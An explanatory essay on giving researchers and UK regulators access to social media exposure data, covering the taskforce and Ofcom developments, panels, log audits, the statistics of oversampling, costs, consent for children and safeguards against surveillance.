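The Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce, a group of independent experts set up by the publicly funded programme Smart Data Research UK, published its final report on 9 September 2026. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) lists the three routes to data that the taskforce recommends: automated collection of public posts, data donation and an independent intermediary created by law. The intermediary could approve researchers, arrange secure access and give platforms a single organisation to deal with.

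*Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, by the report's lead author (Boutopoulou, 2026), describes how each route would develop. Regulators would first clarify the rules on collecting public posts, and Parliament could later protect researchers who do so in the public interest. Data donation would become more standardised and eventually continuous, so that researchers could look up new videos before many of them disappeared. The taskforce also wants a legal defence fund for researchers whom platforms threaten or sue.

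The interim report *Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms* (Orben, Dommett and colleagues, 2026) recommended a secure repository for the most urgently needed data and a legal right for approved researchers to request more. It also recommended that platforms document their data and define their variables consistently, which would make figures easier to compare over time.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 already allows the government to create a system of researcher access. In June 2026, Orben and colleagues complained that the government had published no plan to do so, almost a year after Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had set out the options. Boutopoulou wrote in September that a government consultation was forthcoming. The government does not appear to have published a response to the final report yet.

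Ofcom has begun to collect figures for its own use. In February 2026 it ordered Meta, TikTok and X to provide data, including how many users had been exposed to harmful content, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026). The companies challenged the orders and lost in the High Court that October. Hudson (2026), in *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom*, calls the case the first legal test of Ofcom's power to demand such data under the Online Safety Act.

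Crane (2026), in *Amy Rogers KC, Christopher Knight KC, Rupert Paines and Hannah Slarks*, writes that the case concerned a "rolling data-gathering regime", so Ofcom may be able to track reach over time. To measure repeated exposure, Ofcom would have to ask how many users saw such content ten or 50 times, and find a way to check the answers.

### Outside researchers inside companies

The report by Knott and colleagues, published by the Global Partnership on AI in November 2022, proposes that outside researchers work inside a platform to study whether its recommender system influences users' attitudes to terrorist and violent extremist content. The researchers and company engineers would agree on a method and register it in advance. The researchers would then check that the company carried out the study as planned, and the researchers and the company would publish the results together. The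 OECD now hosts the report but does not endorse its views.

Knott and colleagues cite a Twitter study as a model. When Twitter introduced a personalised feed in 2016, it kept a control group on the chronological one. The study compared more than 11 million users in this group with 46 million others during part of 2020. The personalised feed increased the visibility of political posts in every country examined, often more than doubling it.

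With a permanent control group, a company could repeat this comparison every month. Researchers could then check whether a result from an election campaign also held at other times. The company's logs may contain extremist posts that moderators later removed, which outsiders can rarely recover.

The report also discusses a proposal for more detailed transparency reports. Platforms would count how often their systems recommended extremist posts to different groups of users, before and after moderators acted on those posts. Companies and citizens' groups had more concerns about this proposal than about the report's other suggested trials, partly because such detailed counts might help someone identify individual users.

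These plans relied on companies' cooperation. Twitter had agreed to take part in a related trial, but Elon Musk's takeover was announced just as the report went to press. The EU's powers to demand data could make such studies less dependent on who owns a company.

### Joining panels, logs and test accounts

A regulator could combine these methods in one system built around a randomly chosen panel of people who agree to record their screens or donate their viewing histories. Their records would be real rows of the exposure table and could cover several services. Platforms would supply totals, such as the number of users in each age group and their average viewing time, so statisticians could correct the panel's weights.

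Statisticians shouldn't weight the panel to match a figure they are using the panel to check. Suppose TikTok reports that 1.5% of users receive at least 20 dieting videos in a day, but the panel's figure is 3%. Adjusting the weights until the panel also gives 1.5% would hide the disagreement.

Investigators could use test accounts to study what causes patterns in the panel. If teenagers who search for exercise routines often start to receive videos about extreme dieting, the searches may be responsible, or the teenagers may already have been watching similar videos. To test the effect of the searches, investigators could copy a consenting panel member's history into several test accounts, then search for exercise routines on only some of those accounts.

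Inspectors with legal powers would check the platform's logs. With the panel members' permission, they would compare recordings with the log entries for the same people at the same times. They should choose the people and dates afterwards, so that the company can't prepare those records in advance.

For example, inspectors might pick one clearly visible video from each of 3,000 recordings. If all 3,000 videos are in the logs, they can be 95% confident that the logs omit no more than about one such video in 1,000. If 150 are missing, the logs omit about 5%, and the inspectors can look for a common cause, such as videos that started automatically. Checking 300 videos from each of ten people would give much weaker evidence, because a single fault could affect everything one person saw.

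The comparison also reveals gaps in the recordings, such as videos that appeared too briefly for a screenshot. Matching records only confirm what the service showed, so independent reviewers would still have to check whether the platform had labelled the videos correctly.

### Recruiting more people at high risk

Even a large panel contains few people from a small group. Suppose 1% of users are at high risk of an eating disorder, and a regulator wants to know what share of them received at least 20 dieting videos in a day during the past month. If the true share is *p* and the panel includes *n* people at high risk, the standard error of the estimate is

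√(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

| Panel | People at high risk | Standard error if the share is 30% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random panel of 10,000 | About 100 | 4.6 points | 21–39% |
| Panel with extra recruitment | 1,000 | 1.4 points | 27–33% |

If the share fell from 30% to 20% the next year, two separate random panels of 10,000 might not reliably show the fall, because the standard error of the difference would be about six points. With 1,000 people at high risk in each panel, the standard error would be about two points, and the fall would be clear.

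A random panel would need 100,000 members to include 1,000 people at high risk. A short questionnaire would be a cheaper way to find them, but it would misclassify some people. If it identified 80% of people at high risk and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else, researchers would have to question 125,000 people to find 1,000 at high risk, and would also flag about 6,200 others. If everyone flagged agreed to take part, researchers would have to record what about 7,200 people see, or assess them more carefully first.

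The questionnaire would also miss 250 people at high risk, perhaps because they hide their symptoms. If the people it misses have worse feeds than the people it flags, the estimate will be too low however many people researchers recruit. Following some people the questionnaire didn't flag would help reveal this error.

To describe the whole population, researchers must also give the extra recruits less weight, as Barb did with the extra households in its television panel.

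### The cost of a permanent system

Keeping a panel going may cost more than starting one. The National Internet Observatory loses about 21% of its participants a month. At that rate, a panel of 10,000 would need 2,100 new members every month, or about 25,000 a year. Paying each member £10 a month would cost £1.2 million a year, before recruitment, software and staff.

Platforms have costs too. X called Ofcom's demand "the most burdensome" it had received from any regulator, according to *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* (Stanciuc, 2026). InternetUA's *Meta, TikTok та X програли суд проти британського регулятора* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting, adds that X expected to spend millions of pounds complying. Meta said after the ruling that collecting information on this scale was neither necessary nor proportionate.

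A regulator could reduce the burden by asking for random samples. If 1% of users are heavily exposed to harmful content, a random sample of one million accounts would measure that share with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points. Counting everyone would add little precision, except for very small groups. Sampling would also expose fewer people's records to mistakes or misuse.

### Consent and children

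Companies rarely ask users for specific consent to experiments on their feeds. Knott and colleagues point out that the major platforms' terms of service already allow such tests. Twitter's lawyers decided that its study needed no further consent, because the company had created the control group for business reasons.

A permanent panel needs a higher standard of consent, because its members share far more with outsiders. Someone who agrees to a study of dieting videos has not necessarily agreed to a later study of their political reading. Researchers should ask for consent again when the purpose changes, and separately before comparing a recording with a platform's logs. Members also need to be able to leave without losing payments they have earned.

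Children are especially important to include, and most donation studies leave them out. In the report by Orben and colleagues, Megan Wood of the Born in Bradford health study says that researchers ask children how long they spend online, which reveals nothing about what they see there. She wants to make it easy for young people to donate their data.

Researchers would normally need both a younger child's agreement and a parent's permission. But a parent who saw the recordings might learn that the child was gay or was seeking help for abuse at home. Researchers should therefore keep the recordings from parents and explain this before anyone joins.

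Researchers must also decide what to do if a recording suggests that a child is in danger. Ignoring it would be wrong, but intervening may change what the child watches afterwards. They could keep the feed recorded before the intervention and analyse later viewing separately. They would need staff to review urgent cases quickly, since an alert a month later may be useless. Test accounts registered as children avoid these problems but can't replace real children's records.

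### Preventing surveillance of readers

A system that records what people read could help a government identify who reads its critics. Smart Data Research UK's *Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce* says the taskforce seeks access to "aggregated platform data" and is "not about monitoring individuals". But measuring repeated exposure requires someone to count what each person saw, even if the published results contain only totals. Safeguards must therefore cover the individual records as well as the results.

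The risk depends partly on the type of intermediary. Ofcom's *Researchers' access to information from regulated online services* includes one model built around a data repository and another in which the intermediary sends notices to platforms. A repository could preserve evidence that platforms might delete, but a single leak or abusive order could expose many people's histories. For routine measurement, a safer design would leave the logs with the platforms, have them calculate agreed totals, and let inspectors check a small sample of users who consent.

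Even totals can reveal what one person saw if researchers publish them often. Suppose a weekly table reports that three of 50 girls in a town's panel saw self-harm videos. One girl leaves, nobody else's viewing changes, and the next table reports two of 49. Anyone who knows who left can work out that she had seen the videos. A minimum group size of 30 wouldn't prevent this. Publishing less often, using larger areas or adding random noise would make her viewing harder to infer.

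The panel's operator should be independent of the government, and the law should bar police, immigration officials and advertisers from using its records. The operator should also delete raw recordings after a fixed period and publish every question officials ask it. Otherwise, a regulator could begin by counting videos that encourage self-harm and later count lawful criticism of ministers. Even without names, such figures could help a government decide which critics to pressure.
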